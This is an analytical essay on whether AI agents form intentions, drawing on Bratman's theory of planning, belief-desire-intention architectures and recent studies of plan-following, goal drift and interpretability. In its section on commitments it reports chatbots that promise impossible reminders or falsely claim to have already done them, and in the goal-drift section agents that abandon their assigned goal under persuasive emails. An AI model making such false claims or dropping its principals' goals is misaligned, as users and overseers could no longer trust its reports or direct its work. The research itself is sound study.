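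Without robust optimality, the behavioural version of the test counts far too many outcomes as intended. By this test, a thermostat intends to warm the room because it switches the heating off when the sun warms the room instead. The test also implies that Davidson's climber loosens his grip intentionally, although only nerves cause him to do so. If he learned that a ledge was about to take the other man's weight, he would calm down and keep his grip. He passes the test because his behaviour changes when relief from the weight is guaranteed.

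Varying the situation further rules out both the thermostat and the climber. If someone rewired the thermostat so that its "on" signal cooled the room, it would still send that signal when the room was cold. Requiring robust optimality excludes the climber in much the same way as Smith's appeal to rational capacities does. One successful test is therefore not enough for the shop's agent. If it intends the return, it should also switch to a bank transfer when the refund tool is broken, and stop using the refund tool if it starts charging customers.

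However, some very simple systems are robustly optimal. In the refund example, a few lines of code that calculate the scores for calling and waiting and pick the higher satisfy both versions of the definition, because the definition doesn't specify how rich the causal model must be. Davidson would have denied that such a program intends anything, for the same reason he denied that a chess program plays chess.

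*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers an even simpler case, a learner that repeats whatever earned rewards in the past without predicting what its actions will lead to. The paper uses a definition from legal philosophy, on which intending an outcome means wanting it, believing that the action might bring it about, and acting because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning, so the learner might qualify, though the paper concedes that this may stretch the idea of belief too far. Ward and colleagues reply to such worries that the better one can model a system as a rational agent, the more appropriate it is to ascribe intentions to it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) develops a measure of how goal-directed a system is, based on Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has goals to the extent that ascribing them helps to predict its behaviour.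 Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree helps with erratic systems, but probably not with the few lines of code, whose behaviour can be predicted perfectly by assuming that they pursue refunds. The test can support the claim that an agent was pursuing a certain outcome, but it can't establish that the agent has the kind of mind in which pursuing an outcome amounts to having a reason.

### One decision at a time

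The formal model contains a single decision. Ward and colleagues treat that decision as the choice of a policy for a whole task, and argue that this choice fixes the agent's later decisions in advance. This is true within the model, but a tool-calling agent doesn't choose a policy at the start. It produces each call from its current context, and may intend the return when it looks up the order but intend something else three steps later.

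Other proposals try to measure whether an aim persists. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring agents from 0 to 4 on each of five features of their behaviour, including how well they maintain a plan under interruption, and averaging the results. They say that nobody has validated the proposal yet. Because the scores are averaged, even an agent with no stable purpose would score 3.2 if it got full marks on the other four features, which would place it in the second-highest of their five levels of intentionality.

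*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) tracks an "intention quotient" over time, though it notes that researchers have not yet agreed on a formal definition of intention. An agent is committed to a goal if, from some point onwards, its quotient stays high and drops substantially only when the agent believes it has achieved the goal or no longer can. If the shop's agent were committed to returning the money, its quotient should stay high when a refund call fails because of a missing bracket, and fall once the agent reads "refund issued".

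## Bratman's account of intention as commitment to a plan

A clerk who decides on Monday to issue a refund on Friday has an intention for four days before she acts on it. Davidson identified such an intention with an all-out judgement in favour of acting. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argued that the intention also commits the clerk to a plan, which shapes what she thinks about until Friday.

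### Why beliefs and desires are not enough

People settle some matters in advance because they have little time to think and because much of what they do depends on what they and others will do later. If the clerk put off deciding on the refund until Friday, the accounts department could not set the money aside, and she would have to keep weighing the same considerations all week. An agent with unlimited time to think might do well with only beliefs and desires, consulting them again at every moment and doing whatever then looked best.

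A desire doesn't settle what to do, however strong it is. The clerk can rationally want to finish every refund today and also want to leave early, even if she knows she can't do both. But it would be irrational for her to *intend* to do both.

Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* gives the example of someone planning a weekend's meals for a family of four. The planner intends to cook pasta on Saturday, so they need to get the ingredients, and they form a further intention to go to the grocery shop. The plan is partial. It includes cheese but not how many grams, and it leaves open whether the pasta or the oil goes into the trolley first. It also narrows what the planner has to think about, so they don't consider visiting a music shop.

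An intention therefore has several roles. It controls conduct, because the agent acts on it when the time comes unless she has changed her mind. It also requires her to find means of carrying it out and rules out incompatible options, and she tends not to reconsider it. *Rational Planning Agency* (Bratman 2017) lists the rational demands that go with these roles as consistency, means-end coherence and stability over time. The clerk must be able to carry out all her plans together, given what she believes. She must intend the steps she thinks necessary, and she must not drop a plan for no reason.

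Niko Kolodny and others have asked why anyone should obey these demands, and whether they require anything more than mental tidiness. Bratman answers that planning is useful, but concedes that its general usefulness does not fully explain why breaking a demand is irrational in a particular case. To complete the explanation, he connects the demands to self-governance.

The demand for consistency also separates intentions from aims. Bratman imagined someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each game has a target, and the games are linked so that nobody can hit both. It makes sense to try for both targets, because that improves the chances of hitting one, but the player can't rationally intend to hit both. The counterfactual test that Ward and colleagues propose would count whichever target the player hits as intended. An agent can therefore pass that test without the kind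 of commitment Bratman describes.

Some philosophers hold that intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani thinks that whether they are right hardly matters for designing an artificial agent, since the design may need a separate role for intentions either way. It also matters little for the shop's agent, at least at first, because we can ask whether anything in the agent plays the role of an intention before asking what that thing consists of.

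### Intentions as data in a program

In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent, later called IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture). As Cariani describes it, the program stores beliefs, desires, intentions organised into plans, and a library of all the plans available to it. Suppose the program has adopted a plan to return 40 euros to a customer. One component looks for ways to do this, such as the refund tool or a bank transfer. A filter removes options that conflict with existing plans, such as turning the same 40 euros into a voucher. A deliberation process then compares the remaining options and adds the best one to the plan.

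IRMA is a *belief-desire-intention* system. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) distinguishes three versions of this approach. Bratman's is a philosophical account of people as planners. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed a logic that defines beliefs, goals and intentions exactly in terms of time and possible worlds. Programmers then built frameworks that represent beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures. In these frameworks, one function checks new information against the agent's existing beliefs, and a deliberation process uses all three structures to choose and execute actions. The practical system that Rao and colleagues built drew on the Procedural Reasoning System, which *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) describes as one of the earliest implemented systems of this kind.

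In these programs, an intention has its roles because a programmer put them there. An entry on the list of intentions leads to action because the program executes it, and it excludes other options because the filter compares those options with it. Anyone who can read the code can check this. With a language model in a loop, researchers need experiments to find out whether a sentence such as "I will refund the second charge" has any of these roles.

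*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends building controls from older agent systems around language models. The agent's intention is a structured plan or a queue of tool calls, which the scaffold works through unless something triggers reconsideration, such as new evidence, a failed precondition or too much risk. An agent built this way would be committed to its plan by design, though much of that commitment would be in the scaffold rather than the model.

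### When to reopen a question

An agent needs to be able to abandon a plan when circumstances change. Cariani describes someone who has bought train tickets and booked a hotel to see a musical in New York when a favourite artist announces a concert in Washington. *Reconsideration* is reopening the question of what to do. If the person chooses the concert, *revision* follows, and they have to cancel the hotel booking and drop everything else that depended on the New York trip.

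IRMA handles reconsideration with a *filter override*, which lets an incompatible option back into deliberation. The override has to be cheaper to compute than deliberation itself, because otherwise the agent might as well deliberate about everything all the time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack left its content open. Pollack and Marc Ringuette later supplied a rule for Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes keep appearing. The agent reconsiders if

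$$\text{points}_{\text{new}} - \text{points}_{\text{current}} > v$$

A high $v$ makes the agent stick to the hole it has chosen. If $v$ is minus infinity, the agent deliberates about every option. In a simpler Tileworld, David Kinny and Georgeff compared agents that reconsidered at every clock tick, after a fixed number of ticks, or only after filling the current hole. They called the last kind "bold", though Cariani would call it stubborn. Bold agents did best when the world changed slowly, and agents that reconsidered constantly did best when it changed very fast.

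A rule about points is of no use outside Tileworld. A more general rule could compare how desirable the two options are overall, but working that out is what deliberation does, so the rule would save almost nothing. Other researchers treat reconsideration as reasoning about whether to reason. In one of their models, the agent compares its distance from its chosen hole with a figure based on its average distance from other squares and the number of new holes. Cariani objects that this is just a rough test of the environment under a grander name. He proposes testing cheap features directly. Let $d_i$ be something that makes options desirable and that the agent can know at almost no cost. The agent should reconsider if, for at least one such feature,

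$$d_i(\text{new}) - d_i(\text{current}) > \tau_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is a threshold for that feature. The new option must also answer the same question as the current one.

Suppose the shop's agent has decided to refund the second payment of 40 euros. Before the agent pays, the customer writes that her shoes are too small and that she would now rather exchange them for a pair that costs 80 euros, using the second payment to cover the difference. The refund and the exchange are both options for what to do with that payment. One feature that is easy to compute is whether the customer is currently asking for an option. If the exchange scores 1, the refund scores 0 and the threshold is 0.5, the agent should reopen the question. It may still end up paying the refund, for example because the more expensive pair is out of stock. If the customer had only said that she liked the colour, the agent should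 have kept its decision.

Cariani proposes his rule for designers and says it still needs to be compared with its rivals in simulations. It fits Bratman's view that people mostly reconsider, or fail to, out of habit, and that this is rational if the habit is reasonable. That view makes the requirement easier for a language model to meet, because a trained tendency to reopen questions at the right moments would be enough, and the model would not have to deliberate about whether to deliberate.

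### Where the shop's agent keeps its plan

In a plain agent loop, the plan is a piece of text, such as "confirm the duplicate, refund 40 euros, email the customer".

| Role of an intention | Belief-desire-intention program | Plain agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| Controls conduct | The program executes the stored plan | The plan is part of the input from which the model computes its next call |
| Poses the problem of means | A component searches for ways to complete the plan | The model often writes out further steps, but nothing makes it do so |
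| Filters out options | A filter removes whatever conflicts with the plan | Conflicting calls may become less probable, but they remain possible |
| Resists reconsideration | The question stays closed unless the override reopens it | The model computes every call afresh, so no question is ever formally closed |
| Meets demands of consistency | The program can check for conflicts | Nothing checks unless the scaffold does |

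By default, the plan is only in the context window. If the conversation outgrows the window, the scaffold has to cut or summarise the text, and the plan can disappear. Some scaffolds also give the model a tool for keeping a task list and can copy the list back into the context before each step. A memory file lasts beyond the conversation, but it has no effect until something loads it into the context.

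Wherever the plan is kept, the model receives it as text among other text. The model follows the plan mostly because of what it learned in training, both from human writing, where people who announce a plan tend to carry it out, and from reinforcement on finished tasks. A scaffold can also help enforce the plan from outside the model, for example by blocking a refund that is not on the task list.

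When the customer asks for the exchange, the context contains a plan to refund and a message that conflicts with it. If the agent switches to the exchange, it may have reconsidered, or it may just be following the latest message. If it pays the refund anyway, it may be committed to the plan, or it may have failed to take in the message. A single run doesn't show which explanation is correct. It would be better evidence if the agent ignored the remark about the colour, reopened the question when she asked for the exchange, and then also dropped the email announcing a refund.

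### The inverted task list

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini think that the sentences stored by *language agents* have the roles of beliefs, desires and plans. In these agents, a scaffold records sentences about what the agent has observed and what it should do, and passes them to a language model at fixed points in the loop. On their view, the architecture gives each sentence its role, so a sentence that the scaffold stores and uses as a plan is a plan.

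One critic replied with a hypothetical case about BabyAGI, an early open-source agent that kept its tasks in a queue. A programmer wraps the queue in a function that stores the opposite of every task and inverts it again when the agent reads it. The queue contains "do not refund order 4411", but the agent refunds the order. The stored sentence evidently doesn't have the role its English meaning suggests.

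Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept the example but deny that it refutes them. Different architectures can give the same sentence different roles, but they claim that, for any given agent, one can work out from its architecture how to translate what it stores. In the modified BabyAGI, "do not refund order 4411" is a plan to refund the order, as anyone who has read the code can see.

This reply deals with the inverted queue, because the inversion is a line of ordinary code. But the code only determines when a sentence reaches the model and in what wording. The model's response depends on its weights, which nobody can read the way they read code. Given the same task list in the same scaffold, one model might work through it while another did not follow it. The same stored sentence would then be a plan in one agent and only a note in the other, though the architecture around the two models was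 identical. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that claims about how safe such agents are need empirical testing, and the same seems true of the claim that the sentences these agents store are plans.

### Whether agents carry out their plans

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes three records of an agent's work: the plan it states, the log of its tool calls, and its final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the scaffold records the log, so researchers can use the log to check the other two.

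Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether three recent open models carry out the plans they state in household games, web browsing and programming. Each model first wrote a plan, then worked in an ordinary *ReAct* loop with the plan in its context. A run counted as keeping to the plan if its actions matched all the checkable steps in the stated order, with extra actions allowed in between. Depending on the model and the task, between 12 and 68 per cent of runs did so. Models kept to longer plans less often. On one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 39 per cent of its plans with four or five steps, but only 6 per cent of those with more than ten.

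Forgetting a plan and sensibly changing it look the same in these figures. A clerk who looks up an order and finds that the bank has already reversed the payment, for example, should not go on to the next step. But Oota and colleagues found that forcing agents to follow a planning structure helped, which it should have done very little if most departures were sensible. They built separate programs that took the model through each of four planning styles, including one that revises the plan after every step. Success rose from 48 to 92 per cent on the household game and from 36 to 44 per cent on programming tasks. However, the style that did best on the household game tries several plans and picks the most promising run, so some of that gain probably came from extra attempts rather than firmer commitment.

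*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) found that reminders also help. It examined 21,120 runs by programming agents that had been given a plan to follow, and repeating the plan at intervals reduced violations and improved success. Without a plan, the agents fell back on routines from their training, which were often incomplete. They did worse with a poor plan than with none, which suggests that they heed plans to some extent, including ones they would do better to question.

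An agent that intends to do something later also has to remember to do it at the right time, an ability psychologists call *prospective memory*. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, test this in a simulated week during which an agent has to carry on with one activity and notice when other tasks fall due. The best result, from an agent based on GPT-5.4, was an F1 score of 65.1 per cent. F1 combines the share of due tasks that the agent carries out with the share of its actions that were in fact due. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes keeping an intention from recognising an opportunity to act on it, because an agent can retain the right intention and still fail to act on it at the right time.

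A chatbot that runs only when a user writes to it can't act later on its own, so it can't keep a promise to send a reminder tomorrow. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, sent models 293 requests of this sort. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open models failed in 45.9 per cent of their responses, by promising something impossible or claiming to have done it already. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed in 4.4 per cent, though it also judged the responses.

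Telling the open models when they would run nearly halved their failures when they could do nothing, but made no difference when they had a scheduling tool. All the models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised a reminder and then ended their turn without calling the tool that would create it. If someone intended to send the reminder and knew what that required, this would be a failure of means-end coherence. It may be more accurate to say that the models produced a promise with no intention behind it.

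### Keeping to a goal over a long run

Even if an agent follows its steps for a while, its goal may shift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this *goal drift*. They gave models the role of a portfolio manager in a simulated stock market, with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. News stories and emails then pressed for the other goal without ever ordering a change. The drift score compares the share of the budget that went into stocks suited to the original goal in an undisturbed run, $\phi_b$, with the share in the test run, $\phi_e$:

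$$GD = \phi_b - \phi_e$$

A negative difference counts as zero. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores reached 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Telling agents to pursue the goal and ignore everything else reduced the drift in every case.

Some of this drift might be reconsideration. The most effective messages appealed to the models' trained concern to be helpful, harmless or honest, for example by describing what a change would do for pension funds. A human manager might also reconsider after such an email. But the agents' instructions assigned them a goal, and on Bratman's account, someone shouldn't abandon a plan every time a competing consideration comes up.

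In another version of the test, agents first had to pursue profits as a means to reducing emissions, then switch to reducing emissions directly once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell old ones. To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length, and most of the drift went away. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. Arike and colleagues suggest that agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

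If they are right, the same habit can look like commitment. An agent that keeps buying low-emission stocks because it has bought them thirty times will resist pressure very well but fail to switch when its own plan requires it. The stability Bratman describes is different, because a committed agent holds to its plan, not to its past behaviour.

Those models date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025, and all the newer ones resisted the emails and news stories almost completely over 30 steps. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning before it acted, generally identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing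 it. A good human manager who inherited a mismanaged fund would ask what the fund was for and would not treat her predecessor's trades as her own decisions.

Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the instructions halfway through a run, without announcing the change. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently continued with the old goal, although Sonnet switched well when it reasoned first. Continuing would resemble commitment only if the models had noticed the change and set it aside because of what they had already done, and the researchers could not tell whether this had happened or the models had missed the change.

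### Revising a plan when the customer changes her mind

When the customer asks for an exchange instead of a refund, the agent can keep some of its work. The exchange also depends on the order lookup and the confirmation that the second charge is a duplicate. The agent must reword its draft email, and it can no longer use the manager's approval for the refund. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) studies this choice between keeping, patching and discarding earlier results. In its example, an agent looking for a hotel has filtered the options by location, then by rating. If the user now wants to be near the airport, the agent must redo both filters, even though the user's rating preference hasn't changed, because the rating filter was applied to the old list.

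Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule that looks at each result separately can always get this right, since a step can become invalid merely because an earlier one did. The experiments support this. On 188 artificial planning problems, GPT-4o judged the earlier results one at a time, reused 30 that were out of date, and achieved only 28 per cent of the possible savings. When it had only to classify what kind of change the user had made, and an ordinary program traced the consequences, it made no such errors and achieved all the savings, as did two other models. On 1,080 travel-planning problems, a program with correct labels saved 43 per cent compared with starting again and reached the right result every time. Keeping every earlier result gave the right result in only 67 per cent of cases.

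The findings cover only a few models, and the changes of mind came from templates or paraphrases, not from real users. They also rest on the assumption that the agent can discard a result, which it can't do with money it has already sent. If the customer asks for the exchange after the refund has gone through, the agent must ask her to pay again.

In another of Chowdhury's tests, GPT-5's task changed but its earlier work was kept. The model passed 11 per cent of the time when it had the full history in its context, no better than when it started over, and 52 per cent when it had a short statement of what it had done and what remained. A plan seems to guide the model better when the scaffold stores it separately than when the model has to recover it from a long transcript.

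A rational agent should also drop a plan that has become impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested this by describing 50 problems to models in plain language, while a hidden formal model determined which actions were possible and whether any plan could succeed. The best system that wrote out a whole plan in advance solved 78 per cent of the solvable problems. The best agent that acted step by step solved 40 per cent, even though it could also have planned everything before acting. Across both groups, models recognised that a problem had no solution in only 32 of 360 attempts.

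The agents checked the current state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, and most failed runs ended when they tried something impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare them to the bold agents of Tileworld. The test was strict, because a single impossible action ended a run, and it used versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 that had no training in long reasoning. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about current models. But the study shows that an agent can stick to a goal merely because it never checks whether the goal is still possible.

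### Planning as simulation

All this assumes that Bratman described planning correctly, which a 2026 conference abstract, *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, disputes. For Bratman, forming an intention ends deliberation about what to do and starts deliberation about how to do it. In model-based reinforcement learning, which many cognitive scientists use to explain human choices, an agent learns how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another, then decides by simulating sequences of actions and comparing the expected results. In experiments where a first choice affects which options come next, people's first choices reflect both how likely each later option is to come up and how rewarding it is. The abstract concludes that planning is part of deliberation rather than a step that follows it, and that people select ends and means together.

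The criticism is right about many decisions. The clerk may decide on a refund partly because the refund tool makes it easy, so she considers the means before she has settled on the end. But the criticism doesn't remove the need for intentions. Someone who has simulated the options still has to stop and act on the result, and someone with little time can't rerun the simulation at every step. An agent that did would be like the Tileworld agent that reconsiders at every tick and does well only when the world changes very fast.

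Given this criticism, the question is whether the shop's agent simulates outcomes when it decides. Its training by reinforcement learning does not show that it does, because that training only adjusted its weights. If its network does simulate outcomes, the agent may be planning even when it writes no plan down. Finding out whether language models look ahead in this way requires examining their activations.

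### Consistency and unity of purpose

Nicholas Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that philosophers who take beliefs and goals to be internal states with content that cause behaviour should add coherence among an agent's goals as a condition of agency. On their view, a system could have many such states that constantly work against one another. Views like Dennett's, which judge by behaviour whether a system has goals, already guarantee some coherence, because nobody can explain chaotic behaviour by ascribing goals.

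Shea calls an agent coherent, roughly, when it doesn't undermine with one action what it is trying to achieve with another. For example, someone at a buffet may want to eat a lot and also want her friends to think well of her. She has to weigh these goals in a fairly stable way, or she will keep spoiling each for the sake of the other. Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree and notes that people are often incoherent too. He also argues that the more sophisticated a system's ways of pursuing goals become, the more it needs mechanisms to keep them consistent.

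The stock-trading experiments contain a clear example of what he means. In one, models took over a fund that was due to switch from cutting emissions to making profits. Most recognised the new goal and put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks, but they kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited, even though their instructions told them to use the whole budget. The shop's agent would make a similar mistake if it arranged the customer's exchange and then also sent her the 40 euros meant to pay for it. A rule in the scaffold could prevent that mistake by allowing each payment to be used only once, but it would not give the agent a stable way of weighing its goals in cases the rule's author had not foreseen.

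## Whether the network itself looks ahead

A plan in the context window is readable text, but the network may also settle on a refund in its activations before it writes a word. The agent could then have an intention that doesn't appear in any plan. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, examines this possibility in *Intention-like representations in language models?* and explains his argument in the *Iwan Williams* episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast.

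### Five properties of intentions

Williams takes five properties from the philosophical literature. One is that an intention has a *directive function*, meaning that it serves to change the world, whereas a belief serves to match it. If the clerk believes that the customer has her 40 euros back and learns that she hasn't, the clerk should drop the belief. If the clerk instead intends the customer to have the money, the clerk should pay her.

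Intentions also vary in *distality*, or how far ahead they reach, from clicking one's fingers now to retiring in thirty years. They vary in *abstraction* too, since a dancer may intend an exact sequence of movements, while someone who intends to get a well-paid job leaves nearly all the details open. The remaining properties, *commitment* and a role in *planning*, come largely from Bratman.

Williams doesn't offer the list as a definition. He thinks a state could have some of these properties and lack others, and that saying which ones it has may be more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

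Even the first property is hard to establish. In a thin sense, a state has a directive function if it helps to cause behaviour. In a richer sense, it must also exist because it had that effect, as hearts exist because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive. Williams points out that a model trained only to predict the next token of existing text generates nothing during that training. A state that now directs its output might therefore be a side effect of something useful for prediction. The richer kind of function is more plausible for the shop's agent if it was trained with reinforcement learning, which uses runs that the model itself produces. If training strengthened a state because it led to correct refunds, the state has the function of producing refunds in the richer sense too.

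### Reading a state and changing it

A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information the probe detects, so researchers also intervene on the network. Besides steering, they can suppress a feature or *patch* the activations, which means copying them from one run into another. Suppose an engineer copies activations from a run in which the customer wants an exchange into one in which she wants a refund. If the agent now calls the exchange tool, the copied activations at least partly determined its choice.

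Probe results also depend on the categories researchers choose. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the example of a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Probes that classified squares as black or white gave very different results from probes that classified them relative to whose turn it was. Similarly, a probe for "duplicate charge" might fail on a network that sorts charges into those the shop owes back and those it doesn't.

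### Opposites and rhymes

Williams assesses two kinds of internal state. The first comes from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd and colleagues, 2024). If a prompt contains the pairs "rich, poor" and "young, old", followed by "up", a model will usually continue with "down". Todd and colleagues traced this ability to a small number of *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They averaged each head's output over many examples of a task $t$ and added the averages together:

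$$v_t = \sum_{h \in H} \bar{a}_{h,t}$$

Here $H$ is the set of heads that matter most for the task, and $v_t$ is the task's *function vector*. Adding the vector for opposites while a model processes only the word "common" makes it produce "rare", with no examples in the prompt. The vector therefore seems to direct the model to do a certain kind of task.

The other kind of state comes from research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues asked whether Claude picks a rhyme only at the end of a line or picks one in advance and writes towards it. They built a simplified stand-in for the network, whose parts imitate the original's but are easier to interpret. They then traced *features*, patterns of activity that correspond roughly to concepts, and the connections between them. An *output feature* is one that promotes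 a particular output.

Claude received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" became active at the end of the first line, before Claude wrote any of the second. The feature raised the probability of ending on "rabbit" and influenced the words leading up to it. Suppressing the feature made that ending unlikely, and replacing it with a feature for another word changed the line. This is good evidence that a network can represent a word well before writing it, and that the representation affects the words that come before it.

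| Property | Evidence for it | Doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Activating the state produces the behaviour | Training may not have selected the state for that effect, and it directs no output while the model is still processing the prompt |
| Distality | Some states concern output at least ten tokens later | Human intentions can reach years ahead |
| Abstraction | The vector for opposites works on many different words | How abstract the content can get is unclear |
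| Commitment | The favoured word usually wins | Rival words stay active and influence the line |
| Planning | The need for a rhyme activates suitable words, which constrain the rest of the line | The constraints don't fully exclude the rivals |

Later work weakens the case for abstraction somewhat. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and found that the vectors had almost nothing in common. They also found other vectors that were more stable across formats. So the state that makes a model give opposites may depend on the question's format, even though it works for many words.

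Williams's verdict is mixed, with commitment the weakest point. Features for "habit" and "grab it" were active alongside "rabbit" and also affected the line, whereas someone who has settled on one holiday doesn't keep partly arranging two others for the same week. Williams also notes that, because of random sampling, the model might choose "rabbit" in only seven runs out of ten. The sampling seems less important than the competing candidates, because at a temperature of zero the model would end on "rabbit" every time, but the other candidates would still influence the words before it.

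Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a Plan B in mind and choose a Plan A that leaves it open, so an active alternative doesn't rule out commitment. That is true, but a person with a fallback has still settled on Plan A. The comparison would need evidence that the network treats "rabbit" as the plan and "habit" as the fallback, rather than just giving "rabbit" a higher score. *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, by Williams and five colleagues, goes further and argues that all three kinds of intention that philosophers have required of artists may arise in some generative models.

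### The next tool

For an agent, the closest equivalent of a planned rhyme is a tool that the network has selected but not yet called. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a request and a list of 15 invented tools. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt over two or three example requests. They then used the difference between two tools' averages to steer the model on a new request, just before it began its answer.

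Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering switched the call to the chosen tool in 56 to 78 per cent of 210 pairings, compared with at most 1 per cent without steering. Reading the choice from the activations was less impressive than changing it, because a separate program that saw only the request could identify the right tool about as well. The activations might therefore have reflected only the topic of the request.

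Steering at the last layer may also do little more than make the first word of a tool's name more likely. If so, it could not switch a call from `get_weather` to `get_news`, because both begin with "get". Wu and colleagues therefore compared their direction with one built only to raise the score of the tool's name. On the three models they examined closely, their direction switched more calls than the other when applied in the middle layers, so part of the choice comes before the network computes its output.

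This is a choice of tool, but not clearly a choice of goal. When the researchers steered a model towards the music tool and asked it to translate "hello" into French, it called the tool with "hello" as the song. A person who intended to translate the word and found they had the wrong tool would look for another way to translate it. By contrast, a model steered from the weather tool to the search tool searched for "weather in Tokyo", which would still serve the user. But the models made similar adjustments when the researchers only supplied the new tool's name, so they may have taken the user's purpose from the prompt and not from the state that selected the tool.

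*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) confirmed the earlier finding that steering can change whether a model calls any tool at all, and found signs of an upcoming call across most layers and token positions. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) found that stronger steering produces more calls. This graded effect resembles the strength of a desire more than an intention, since an intention settles what to do. However, a smooth change in the rate over many requests is compatible with a sharp switch on each one. When Wu and colleagues moved the activations gradually from one tool to another, the call changed at a single point. A thermostat also switches at a single point, so a sharp switch is not enough to establish commitment.

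In these tool-choice experiments, the model made its call without reasoning first. When models do reason first, the evidence conflicts about when they decide. Esakkiraja and colleagues used probes to predict tool calls before any reasoning and then at points throughout it. The predictions became less reliable about 5 per cent of the way through the reasoning but were nearly perfect by the end. The early and late predictions agreed more than 80 per cent of the time. The dip might mean that the choice briefly becomes open again, or only that the activations at that point carry less information about the call.

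*Why2Speak* found almost no sign of the decision until late in the reasoning. But before the model wrote anything, a probe could identify which of five kinds of situation it faced, with a balanced accuracy of 0.506 (guessing would give 0.2). By the end of the reasoning, this accuracy had fallen to 0.335, while the decision had become easy to detect. In those tasks, the network seems to begin with something closer to a belief about its situation and arrive at something closer to an intention only after writing.

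### A map, a goal and a route

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a whole plan inside a model that acts step by step. They had gpt-oss-20b navigate to a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, ranging from no interior walls to a full maze. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time.

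The model's behaviour looked fairly goal-directed. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly affect its performance, and when a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. They suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That association may also explain some of its success with the door.

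Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the activations just before the model began to reason. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal, on average, within two squares of their true positions, but did worse on walls. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the reconstructed one.

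If the reconstruction shows what the model believed, those moves resemble Othello's mistake, since the model would have had a motivating reason that the facts did not support. But some of the matches may be luck. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so a wrong move has a fair chance of being optimal on an inaccurate map.

They also tried to read the next ten moves from the activations all at once. The program that did this could not use its own earlier guesses, which made it harder for the program to work out a route by itself. If it guessed each move at random, it would get the first $N$ moves right with probability

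$$0.25^N$$

which is about 0.1 per cent for five moves. Before the model had reasoned, the program got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time and the first five 7.3 per cent of the time. After the reasoning, it did better on the first move, at 66.5 per cent, but worse on runs of five or more. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the network's emphasis from the general route to the next step.

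Random guessing is a weak baseline, however. A program given only the goal's direction, up and to the right, could pick randomly between those two moves and get five in a row correct about 3 per cent of the time. If the model also tended to go right first and then up, the program could use that tendency to do better. So 7.3 per cent is some evidence of a route, but part of that figure could come from information about the goal's direction alone.

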